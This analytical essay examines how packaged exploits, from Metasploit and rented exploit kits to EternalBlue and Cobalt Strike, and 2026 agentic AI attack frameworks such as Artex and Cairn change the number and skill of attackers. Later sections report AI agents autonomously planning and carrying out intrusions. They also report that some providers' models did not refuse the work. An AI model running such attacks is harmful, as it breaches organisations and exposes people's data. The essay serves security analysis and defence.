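The share of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in the first half of 2026, even though the fall in the median looks like a sharp acceleration. The median fell because of changes after the first month, including a drop in the share of flaws that were more than a year old. The share exploited by the day of publication shows no steady trend either, since it was 23.6% in 2024.

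VulnCheck reports that the number of CVEs published rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited CVEs rose only 10%. It cautions that evidence of exploitation often takes months or years to appear, so the 10% figure may rise.

Other sources report more alarming figures, partly because they count different flaws. Rapid7 (2026) looked only at newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of at least 7 out of 10 and found that the number exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Google's Mandiant unit reported an average time to exploit of five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. An average for recently disclosed flaws leaves out those that attackers will first exploit years later, which make up about a third of VulnCheck's catalogue.

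Recorded dates of first exploitation are often unreliable, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* They collected these dates for 3,756 vulnerabilities from public sources. For 2,401 of them, the date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Only 875 dates came from direct observation, nearly all by honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks on themselves.

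Their first attempt contained a more serious error. One data feed had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and these records accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates. After the correction, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Anyone using the uncorrected data to study how public exploit code affects attacks would have found a link that was partly true by definition.

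### How much of the link is causal

Exploit writers and attackers may simply choose the same flaws, since both have reason to prefer flaws in widely used software and flaws that give full control of a machine. Householder and colleagues found that some types of flaw are much more likely than others to have exploit code published.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 flaws are attractive, and attackers exploit 28% of these and 1% of the rest. Exploit writers publish code for 45% of the attractive flaws and about 2% of the others. Attackers ignore the code, so within each group publication does not change the chance of exploitation.

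| | Flaws | With code | Exploited, with code | Exploited, without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 1,000 | 450 | 126 | 154 |
| Unattractive | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 88 |
| All | 10,000 | 650 | 128 | 242 |

Overall, attackers in the example exploit 19.7% of the flaws with code and 2.6% of those without, a ratio of 7.6. These shares nearly match Kenna's, even though the example assumes no causal effect. Real attackers do use public code, so the true effect is unlikely to be zero, but the ratio of nearly eight isn't enough to determine its size.

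Attacks that begin before the code is published also inflate the link between public code and exploitation. In Kenna Security's 2019 sample, sensors detected 21.1% of first exploitations before the code was public. If the same share applies to the 2017–2020 data, and those flaws are counted as exploited without public code, the chance of exploitation falls from 20% to about 16% for flaws with public code and rises to nearly 3% for flaws without it. This rough correction lowers the ratio from nearly eight to just under six. The true correction could be larger, because attacks often begin before anyone detects them.

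Detection is another source of bias, because a sensor can't report an attack for which nobody has written a signature. Some flaws that appear unexploited may have been attacked without being detected. Public code makes a signature easier to write, so attacks on flaws with public code may be more likely to be detected. The 15-fold figure compares flaws with code to flaws without it, and the study does not report whether signatures were equally good for both. Kenna's finding that signatures arrive later when code precedes the patch doesn't settle this, because all of those flaws had public code.

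Studies that compare attacks before and after a change provide better evidence. In a 2012 study summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Bilge and Dumitraş identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The flaws were the same, so their attractiveness can't explain the increase. But disclosure often releases a technical description, a patch and exploit code within days of each other, and attackers can learn from all three.

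*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) found that attacks spread faster when flaws were fully disclosed to the public than when disclosure was more limited. An earlier version, *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (2012), also reports a higher risk of a first attack under full disclosure. These results support a causal effect of public information on attacks, although full disclosure doesn't always include working code and the two sets of flaws may have differed in other ways.

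A recent surge in disclosures provides another test. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. The firms then disclosed far more flaws in their own products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared them with 26 other large firms outside China that did not yet have access.

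The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with their disclosures. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. It would have risen too if new exploit code had attracted attacks at the old rate. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. This fits the evidence from the Uber case that attackers can run out of time before they run out of targets.

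The result is not strong enough to show that extra code is harmless. Exploitation is so rare that the study can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate rise. Flaws that an AI model finds by reading code may also be less useful to attackers than flaws that people find, even when their severity scores are similar. Three months is also a short wait, since the median delay in VulnCheck's catalogue is 80 days and almost a third of its flaws took more than a year.

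## Whether beginners or organised groups use packaged exploits

Sensors count attempts rather than people, so the high exploitation rate for flaws with Metasploit modules could come from thousands of beginners or from a few busy groups. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier looked for script kiddies among the modules' users and, to their surprise, concluded that the users were well organised.

### A honeypot study of Metasploit

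A beginner's attack traffic looks much like an organised criminal's, so Ramirez-Silva and Dacier searched for traces of a tool that a beginner could use. Their data came from Leurré.com, a network of about 50 honeypot platforms in 30 countries that had been running for almost four years. Each platform monitored three internet addresses. The project had already sorted the attacks into about 150,000 clusters, each a group of attacking machines that interacted with a platform in nearly the same way and so had probably run the same tool.

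To learn what Metasploit traffic looked like, the researchers ran the exploits in version 2.7 with every available payload against a platform in their laboratory, and made about 4,000 recordings. They compared the recordings with the clusters, mainly by which services the attacker contacted and how many packets each machine received. About 19,000 clusters matched. The test was crude, since one exploit alone matched 3,287 clusters, many of which probably had nothing to do with Metasploit.

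They therefore kept a cluster only if its busiest day ever fell within five days of the matching module's first release in Metasploit. The activity around the release also had to be new, or well above the cluster's average for the surrounding two months. About 700 clusters passed.

Activity in these clusters peaked one day after the release and collapsed within another day or two. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier argue that in a large population of beginners, a few would notice the new module, word would spread, and use would rise to a peak and then decline over days or weeks. They infer that the users followed new releases closely and probably had networks of hijacked machines ready to try each module on the whole internet. They accept that secrecy is a poor basis for security, but want people who publish modules to know that doing so helps "well organized entities" with bad intentions.

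The date filter partly produced this result. It would exclude a module that spread by word of mouth for two weeks before peaking, and it favours sharp bursts over gradual changes. A further, fairer test selected clusters that first appeared within two days of any Metasploit release, even if they peaked much later. Activity in these clusters also came in bursts just after the release, but the test added only 80 clusters.

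A rough calculation suggests that the link with release dates is real. The eleven-day window covers about 0.75% of four years, so if the busiest days had fallen at random, about 140 of the 19,000 clusters would have passed, but 700 did. The same calculation makes another test less convincing. That test matched old modules to later Metasploit releases and found about 1,300 more clusters, but with up to seven release dates to match, chance could account for as many as 960 of them. The two largest bursts in that test also came before the release dates, and one of them, from almost 230 machines, hit only two platforms.

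The network was also unlikely to record attacks by beginners. It had only about 150 addresses, so it could detect people who scanned much of the internet but would miss someone who attacked a single school's website. Metasploit's graphical interface made it hard to attack many machines at once, so people who relied on it were unlikely to reach a honeypot. The honeypots only imitated real services, so they could not show what an intruder would have done after getting in.

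Timing is a poor measure of skill, because someone who watches for new modules and controls hundreds of machines may still be unable to write an exploit. The study is fair evidence that some of Metasploit's early users were quick and systematic, but it can't show how many beginners used the framework or whether the organised users were experts.

### Rented exploit kits

The market for exploit kits is better evidence of what users could and couldn't do, because the terms of sale specified what work the customer no longer had to do. The kits of this period attacked web browsers. When someone visited a malicious page, the kit identified their browser and plugins, chose a suitable exploit and, if it worked, installed the customer's malware.

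*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes several levels of service. Customers could buy a kit and run it on their own server. The price of a licence for one kit, Phoenix, was $400 in 2009 and later rose to $2,200. Customers could also rent Blackhole, the most popular kit, for anything from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month. The supplier provided the server, domain names, updated exploits and technical support, but renters still had to attract victims and choose the malware. Other services sold completed infections, so the buyer had to provide only the malware.

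Grier and colleagues analysed about 77,000 malicious web addresses and more than 10,000 programs that such pages installed. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the addresses. The programs belonged to at least 32 families of malware, including password stealers, fake antivirus products and programs that resold access to the infected machine. Blackhole as a whole delivered many families, but 77% of the sites that used kits delivered only one. This suggests one supplier served many separate customers, each with their own malware.

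These customers didn't need to know how to exploit a browser, but many were probably not beginners at crime. They had malware, a source of visitors and a way to profit from infected machines. Most of the gain appears to have gone to people who were unskilled at exploitation but had other skills, and to skilled criminals who preferred to rent exploits. Grier and colleagues counted websites and programs rather than people, so they can't rule out that many small customers paid $50 and achieved little.

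The suppliers also saved themselves work by reusing code. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports an analysis of 18 exploits from the top 20 kits. The crucial code in every one came from published security research, a security company's blog post or an earlier espionage attack. Blackhole's author could afford custom exploits once the business was profitable. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reports that he began buying them for a more expensive kit that he offered to fewer people.

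### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing software built into Windows. An unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017 along with other tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The leak included FuzzBunch, the framework the agency's operators used to manage these tools, so the exploit was already packaged when it became public.

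The sequence below draws on Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar*, Rapid7's *Metasploit the Power of the Community and EternalBlue* (2017), the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), and an FBI affidavit quoted in emptywheel's *In media res*.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch |
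| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 24 April to 2 May | Criminals begin using it to install Adylkuzz, a cryptocurrency miner |
| 9 May | Researchers at the security company RiskSense publish their own version of the exploit |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| By 19 May | Metasploit includes an EternalBlue module |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads around the world |

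The criminals behind Adylkuzz were the first known to use the exploit after it leaked. Proofpoint found a version of their software from 2014, so they apparently added the exploit to an existing criminal operation. In Proofpoint's tests, an unprotected machine connected to the internet joined the mining network within 20 minutes. Three of the payment addresses had received about $43,000 in total.

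Other people may have moved just as fast. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers before WannaCry began. Nobody knows whether one group or hundreds of individuals were responsible.

WannaCry was ransomware that copied itself from machine to machine. The Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes it to a team working for the North Korean government, and accuses the same team of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. These are allegations, and emptywheel doubts the attribution. If it is correct, the attackers were already highly capable. They had used two versions of WannaCry before the large outbreak, and had spread at least one of them with other malware of their own. The third version used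 EternalBlue to spread much faster.

The attackers seem to have saved time by following other people's work. The Justice Department's 2018 affidavit describes visits from a North Korean internet address to a RiskSense researcher's blog on five days between 23 April and 12 May 2017. The researcher had posted on 18 and 21 April about his progress in reconstructing the exploit. The affidavit also says that the attackers later packaged the researchers' code into WannaCry. Rapid7 had stated in May 2017 that, to its knowledge, WannaCry contained no code from the Metasploit module. Both accounts may be right, because one of the researchers had also published a recording of the exploit's network traffic on 27 April, and traces of her work appeared in the malware. Rapid7 acknowledged that the attackers might have copied the recording, but said they still had to write the program that sent the traffic,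 the rest of the malware and a difficult link to a second NSA tool.

WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers, but by early August only about 330 victims had paid, for a total of just over $140,000. If the attackers wanted money, the exploit helped them infect computers, but they still had to get victims to pay.

Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) lists NotPetya, which destroyed data on infected computers, with WannaCry among the attacks that used the leaked NSA tools. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya, which cost three victims nearly $1 billion. People who can write such software are not beginners, but the leak still saved them the work of producing an exploit.

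Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the espionage group of that name had been using a variant of one of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the leak made the agency's framework public. The group delivered the tool with a custom exploit and may have reconstructed it from traffic it captured during an NSA attack.

The Metasploit module arrived too late to help WannaCry's creators, but it may have helped others. Islam, Glyer and colleagues reported in *Threat Actors Leverage EternalBlue Exploit to Deliver Non-WannaCry Payloads* (2 June 2017) that other attackers were using EternalBlue to install two older spying tools. They wrote that the module had "made it easy" to exploit the flaw, which is plausible, but they gave no evidence that these attackers had used the module. The best-documented cases all involve experienced groups that used packaged exploits to save time, and the records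 are too limited to judge what beginners did.

### Cobalt Strike

Exploit kits and EternalBlue get an attacker into a machine, while Cobalt Strike mainly packages the steps that follow. It is a commercial product for penetration testers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cobalt Strike* (2017) describes it as a remote access tool with functions for every tactic in the ATT&CK catalogue. Its users can steal passwords, explore a network and move between machines. It therefore helps at the stage where an attacker would otherwise depend most on practical experience.

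Cobalt Strike's vendor checks its customers, but criminals can buy copies on underground forums or use pirated ones. Proofpoint's *Cobalt Strike* (2021) reports that malicious use of the tool rose 161% from 2019 to 2020. Proofpoint attributed two-thirds of the campaigns it saw from 2016 to 2018 to well-resourced criminal organisations or state-linked groups. From 2019 to 2021, it could attribute only 15% of campaigns to any known group.

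TechRepublic's *How legitimate security tool Cobalt Strike is being used in cyberattacks* quotes a Proofpoint director as saying that criminals seeking money were now "armed similarly" to groups with government backing. The figures suggest that the tool spread more widely, but they are weaker evidence of a fall in skill. A campaign that Proofpoint can't attribute may be the work of an expert, and a shared tool makes attribution harder. Well-resourced groups' share of campaigns fell, but they could have run exactly as many as before if the total grew about 4.4-fold, so the fall doesn't show that they lost interest.

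Skilled attackers have good reasons to use a common tool. Russia's foreign intelligence service used a customised version of Cobalt Strike in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in 2020 and began with tampered updates to widely used network software. Proofpoint points out that developing a replacement would waste time when a good tool already exists. Although defenders can recognise a reused tool more easily, it also provides cover, because investigators can't easily tell one user from another and a company that has hired penetration testers may mistake an attack for a test.

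Proofpoint also believes that Cobalt Strike's ease of use helps less sophisticated attackers. Of the three histories, this one shows the clearest mix of users. Some are skilled groups hiding among other users, some are skilled groups saving time, and a growing number are probably people who could not have built a similar tool. How many users fall into each group is unknown, partly because Proofpoint sees mostly attacks that begin with an email. The mix may also have changed since, as the vendor reported an 80% fall in abuse over two years, according to CyberMaterial's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Declines 80 Percent* (2025).

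### The shortage of attackers' labour

Organised groups have limited time, so they gain from packaged tools even when they could do the work themselves. Sanabria argues that attackers' labour has been the scarce input in cybercrime, and that an ordinary company has been fairly safe because there were so many companies and so few criminals to attack them.

His main evidence is the 2016 Uber breach, in which the attackers' script found more than 100,000 working logins to private code repositories, of which they used only two before their arrest. The script automated almost all of the search for access, but the attackers still had to examine what each login opened, find something valuable, copy it and make money from it.

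The case illustrates how automating one stage can produce far more opportunities than anyone can use, but the figure of 100,000 overstates the labour shortage. The criminals started with the most popular websites, so the unused logins belonged mostly to less prominent targets, and many may have led to nothing worth stealing. The arrests also cut their work short. They might have used hundreds more logins in another year, but two people probably could not have used most of them.

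Sanabria originally worried that AI would relieve this shortage for professional criminals, and thought less about script kiddies. He now believes both groups benefit.

### More attackers or more attacks per attacker

Packaging can increase attacks by making more people capable of them, or by letting each capable person carry out more. In a simple model, the number of attacks in a year is

attacks = number of active attackers × hours each works ÷ hours per attack

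Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 attackers each work 1,000 hours a year and an attack takes 200 hours, of which 80 go on preparing an exploit, 70 on moving through the network and 50 on getting paid. Together they carry out 500 attacks a year. If a packaged exploit cuts preparation to 5 hours, each attack takes 125 hours and the same 100 people can carry out 800 a year. Adding 60 newcomers at the old pace would also raise the total to 800, so a count of attacks can't distinguish faster attackers from more attackers.

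A beginner working alone can carry out an attack only if they can complete the hardest remaining stage, as in the threshold model. An expert spends time on every stage, so a tool that speeds up any of them is useful, even if the expert finds that stage easy. An expert who can reuse an exploit on many victims saves less time per attack, because they would have had to write it only once.

EternalBlue's documented users mostly had malware and experience before the leak, so the exploit mainly saved them work. Rented exploit kits probably saved skilled attackers work too, while also letting in people who couldn't exploit a browser themselves. The harm from the two groups may differ. Newcomers are likely to go after easy victims with whatever the tool can do, while experts can use the time they save to attack difficult targets, or smaller ones that were not previously worth the effort.

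## AI agents combined with attack frameworks in 2026

Someone who uses Metasploit or Cobalt Strike has to decide which tool to run next and what to do when it fails. An agentic offensive framework is security-testing software in which AI agents make those decisions and carry out the steps of an attack with existing tools. These frameworks spread quickly in the second half of 2026, and so did attacks that used them. The FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both issued warnings but describe the benefit to attackers differently.

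### From choosing a module to stating a goal

Artex and Cairn, two free frameworks for penetration testing, require much less from the user than Metasploit does. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the user names a target and an objective, such as breaking into a company's network. AI agents then plan the attack, search for vulnerabilities and try hacking tools on possible entry points. The agents share what they find and change their approach when something fails.

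Cairn does this in a loop, according to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026). At each step, an AI model reviews the facts established so far and takes one action. The framework adds the result to the list of facts, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model decides it has met the goal, when it runs out of options or when the operator stops it.

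Orchestration means choosing the steps of an attack and putting them in order. A Metasploit module packages one exploit, using what its author learned about a single flaw, while an agentic framework packages orchestration as well. This matters because orchestration depends on the practical experience that Collier and Clayton thought intruders needed after the first break-in. In an agentic framework, the judgement comes from a general AI model, which can apply it to situations that nobody prepared for.

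It can therefore help with flaws that no module covers. In the Cairn attacks that Zorz reports, the weaknesses were familiar types. Some were old public CVEs, but others were weak passwords, exposed cloud services and errors in the victims' own web applications. Nobody publishes a ready-made exploit for a mistake that exists on one company's website. Finding even a simple mistake of this kind used to take a person's time.

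According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), Artex relies on AI models from outside suppliers, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and several Chinese models. A user can therefore make the framework more capable by switching to a better model. A Metasploit module, by contrast, becomes less useful as people patch the flaw it exploits.

Anyone can copy Artex for free, but it relies on a model, so someone has to pay for the computing time used in each step of an attack. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable safeguards against this use. Some groups avoided this cost by using Artex to steal access to AI models, then using the stolen access to power further thefts, according to an Amazon investigation summarised in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool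 automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

The two kinds of framework already overlap, since Metasploit 6.5 lets AI applications search for modules and, with permission, run them. The newer kind got wide attention after Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) used the term "agentic offensive frameworks" on 30 October. Google's analysts had reported in September that the more advanced attackers were moving from simple prompts to agentic workflows.

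### How Artex spread

The spread of Artex is unusually well documented because each user has to host a web console, and many leave these consoles visible on the internet, where researchers can count them. The sequence below comes from *ARTEX* (FBI, Greig, Lake, 2026) and The Hacker News's 2026 report *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
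| July (FBI) or August (Greig) | A developer using the name "Autumn-27" releases Artex on GitHub |
| August | Attackers begin using it, at the latest |
| Within ten weeks of release | The project has an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks |
| 8 October | The developer removes the code, and an English translation appears the same day |
| 5 November | The internet-scanning company Censys reports 1,465 machines with exposed consoles |
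| 13 November | The FBI puts the number at more than 1,600 as of early November |
| 24 November | A count that began on 1 June reaches 8,427 consoles |

The two release dates may be only days apart. Ten weeks before the removal was 30 July, so a release at the end of July would fit the FBI's account and nearly match Greig's.

The developer said that Artex was for authorised security testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and took down the code after reports of abuse. By then other people had copies, and the FBI lists modified versions, translations, archived copies and a commercial edition among the ways to get Artex.

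The figure of 8,427 comes from the security company Intezer, which searched records of internet scans made by another company, Validin. Of these consoles, 7,596 first appeared in the 47 days after the removal, or about 1,130 a week. This is consistent with The Hacker News's report of between 900 and 1,300 new consoles a week in that period.

The cause of the increase is harder to determine. The Hacker News contrasts the later rate with August, when fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week. But 831 consoles had appeared before the removal, and at August's rate only a small share of them could date from the summer. Most must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, at an average of well over 100 a week. Use was therefore already growing rapidly before the original code was removed, and the removal coincided with heavy publicity.

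The English translation had nearly 18,500 stars on GitHub by 24 November, roughly ten times the original's total, and people had made more than 6,900 copies of it there. Yet among consoles with a readable title, only 19% were in English, while 80% were in Chinese. Even if every English console appeared after the removal, Chinese versions probably made up most of the later growth. A console's language doesn't reliably identify its operator's language, but the figures suggest that stars and copies are a poor guide to how many people run a tool.

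### What the console counts measure

Intezer's total is much larger than Censys's mainly because Intezer counted every console that appeared over almost six months, while Censys counted only those visible at about the same time. The typical console stayed reachable for only eight days, so most of Intezer's 8,427 were never online at the same time. About 4,200 were online at some point in the last week of the data. That is still nearly three times the Censys figure, and some of the gap probably reflects growth during November.

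Intezer identified consoles by their internet address, so it counted a console again if its owner moved it to another server. On the other hand, no outside scan can find a console behind a firewall, so careful users are the most likely to be missed. Lake's figure has the same limitation, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher.

A console that first appeared in November could not have lasted a month before the count ended, so the short lifetimes do not necessarily mean that many people tried Artex once and lost interest. 1,458 consoles stayed up for at least 30 days. If new consoles appeared at an even pace after the removal, only about 3,600 appeared early enough to reach that age, and around two in five of those did. This rough estimate suggests a sizeable group of persistent users.

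Many consoles belong to researchers and to professionals who test their own organisations' defences. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share that attackers run. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies in the Censys data, or about 150 machines, were running alongside other malicious tools. This does not prove that attackers run those copies, because legitimate testers use many of the same tools as criminals.

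Artex was also the most widely deployed framework in Intezer's data, despite being the newest. Some other frameworks, including Cairn and PentAGI, were already online before the count began, so their totals are too low. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) list several more frameworks that attackers have used, along with general-purpose agent software and custom tools. They warn against treating "Artex" activity as one campaign, because many unrelated operators use it.

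### Reported harm

The FBI's November alert says that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also says that a compromise affecting a backup service from ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, gave attackers a way into more than 2,250 customer accounts. The FBI describes the attackers in the South Korean case as financially motivated, while Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed attackers for the ConnectWise breach.

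The second figure is large because many organisations relied on the same supplier, and one break-in gave access to all their accounts. AI agents therefore didn't achieve 2,250 separate successes, and access doesn't necessarily mean the attackers took anything.

Other reports describe attempts on many organisations. Sabin cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that one group used Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, linked activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November to a single operator, with varying confidence. Both figures are counts of targets, and the number of victims may be much smaller.

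The number of disclosed incidents rose too. Wiz had linked nine incidents to agentic attacks by the end of October, and vendors disclosed another twenty in the next three weeks. Requests to Wiz's incident responders tripled. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that incident response firms were at capacity worldwide and that some were turning clients away. Wiz is part of Google, so the two accounts are not fully independent, and both companies sell security services. Publicity may also have led more organisations to look for intruders and report them.

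The FBI's second alert, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026), describes Artex as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. It lists government and law enforcement among the targets since at least October. Both alerts use "super intelligence" to mean AI, including the cheap models that attackers mostly use.

Not every disruption that autumn involved AI. A series of outages in mid-November affected Microsoft, several banks and US air traffic, and the first FBI alert came out during the outages. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking them to Artex. Sabin describes a separate attack that infected about 178 major websites in less than a day, apparently without AI.

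### The Cairn operations

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes how one group of attackers used Cairn. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 25 operations that the Chinese-speaking group ran against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. According to Zorz's account of the findings, the attackers gained access or took data at 10 of the organisations.

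Unit 42 believes one person or a small team was responsible, and judges with moderate confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China. Seven targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. At a US teachers' union, the framework's logs recorded access to more than a million member records.

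The instructions were often no more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The attackers tried to break into all 19 organisations within two weeks. Thirteen operations used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu and twelve used models from DeepSeek, and neither company's models refused the work. The attackers seem to have compared the models, and they switched to a stronger one for targets that a weaker one had failed to break into.

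The apparent success rate, 10 of 19 organisations breached, is very high but hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the researchers couldn't link every operation to a specific target, so there may have been more than 19 targets. There is also no record of how the attackers would have done without Cairn. They might have breached most of the ten anyway, given more time.

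The attackers chose the targets themselves, ran a customised version of Cairn and added a collection of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. For one target, they supplied login details and other information that someone must have gathered beforehand. Once everything was ready, they could start an operation with a one-line instruction, but they were clearly not beginners.

Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of exploitation without making it more complex. The team's later report, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), also describes AI agents using standard tools, this time in attacks across several kinds of system.

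### The FBI and the NCSC on what attackers gain

According to the FBI, Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations against many targets at once. The NCSC's 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, has a different emphasis. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools the agents ran offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker. But the NCSC post also says that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability".

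The NCSC's two statements are compatible because they are about different layers of software. The agents run scanners and exploits that a typical attacker could already get, and the uplift comes from the framework that directs the agents. The NCSC says that, compared with people working without one, agentic frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale.

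Agents can provide a large uplift just by saving time. In the earlier invented example, an attack takes 200 hours of work: 80 to prepare an exploit, 70 to move through the network and 50 to get paid. If agents reduce each of the first two tasks to 5 hours of human attention, an attack takes 60 hours, and the same people can carry out 3.3 times as many. Spies don't need to extract a payment, so their work falls from 150 hours to 10, and they could carry out 15 times as many attacks. In practice the gain would be smaller, since someone also has to read what they steal.

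Agents can also change which attacks are worthwhile by reducing the time people spend searching for weaknesses. The FBI says Artex is good at finding weaknesses in neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. A skilled person could have found many of these but had better uses for their time. Sanabria argued that ordinary companies were safe because there were few attackers, but this argument is weaker if agents do most of the searching.

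The FBI's claim about expertise is harder to assess, but it is plausible. A beginner with access to Metasploit may not know which module to use or how to interpret a failure, and an agent can do both. The NCSC was writing about a typical attacker, who might already know these things, so it could be right about typical attackers and the FBI could be right about novices. In the threshold model, agents would lower the skill needed for the middle stages of an attack, which would help novices most when no harder stage remained.

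But the public cases offer little direct evidence of beginners succeeding. The Cairn operators had modified their software, and Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise breach to a state-backed group. The FBI's alert also says that Artex lets small groups run several campaigns at once on a scale they couldn't manage before, but this concerns labour more than skill. McCarthy and Ramati note that many Artex users never secure their consoles, which may be a sign of inexperience, although capable attackers can also be careless. Properly supporting the FBI's claim about skill would require evidence that people who fail with ordinary tools succeed with an agentic framework.

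The FBI's emphasis shifted within days. In a post on 17 November, which Stanton quotes, it warned of criminals and state actors running "familiar techniques at machine speed". This warning is close to the NCSC's position.

### People in charge and noisy agents

Human operators still set the goal, and in the documented campaigns they chose the targets. They also have to use what the agents obtain. A framework that steals a customer database doesn't sell it or negotiate a ransom, so packaging orchestration still leaves criminals with much of the work of making money from an attack. This matters less for state-linked groups, which often want the stolen information itself.

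Automation also gives watchful defenders a good chance of noticing an attack. Agents generate a lot of suspicious activity, and Dekel and Fakterman found that they leave distinctive traces. Hultquist told Sabin that thieves may not care about being noticed, since they only need to take something valuable before anyone stops them. The FBI makes a similar point in an alert, which reports that the fastest intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. The alert gives no average.

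Defenders may not keep this advantage. Martin reports an NCSC warning that future frameworks could be built for stealth. Investigators can also recognise a noisy, standard copy of Artex much more easily than a quiet custom tool, so public reports may exaggerate Artex's share of agentic attacks and miss the most careful users.

### What the NCSC predicted

The NCSC had forecast much of this in a 2025 assessment that looked ahead to 2027. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. On the British government's scale of probability terms, "almost certain" means at least 95%.

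According to Tech Monitor, the assessment also predicted that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities and that the already short time between disclosure and exploitation would shrink further. An NCSC press release added that a gap would open between organisations that kept pace with these threats and those that did not.

The 2026 forecasts run to 2028 and put more weight on scale.

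| Forecast | Looking ahead to | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 assessment | 2027 | AI will make parts of intrusion more effective and improve the exploitation of known flaws |
| June 2026 | 2028 | Attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale |
| 2026 annual review | No single date | AI is "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals |
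| November 2026 | 2028 | Britain is likely to face AI attacks on critical infrastructure |

The June judgement comes from *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report by RUSI, a British defence think tank, on a speech by the NCSC's chief executive. The annual review's judgement is in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), and the warning about infrastructure is in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* adds that the NCSC expects gains in ransomware and deception as well as in exploiting flaws. A longer NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, also covers the period to 2028.

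In 2025, the NCSC said only that AI would keep improving some parts of an intrusion, which is more likely to come true than a general increase in speed, scale and efficiency. The change from "almost certainly" to "highly likely" therefore doesn't show that the NCSC became less confident.

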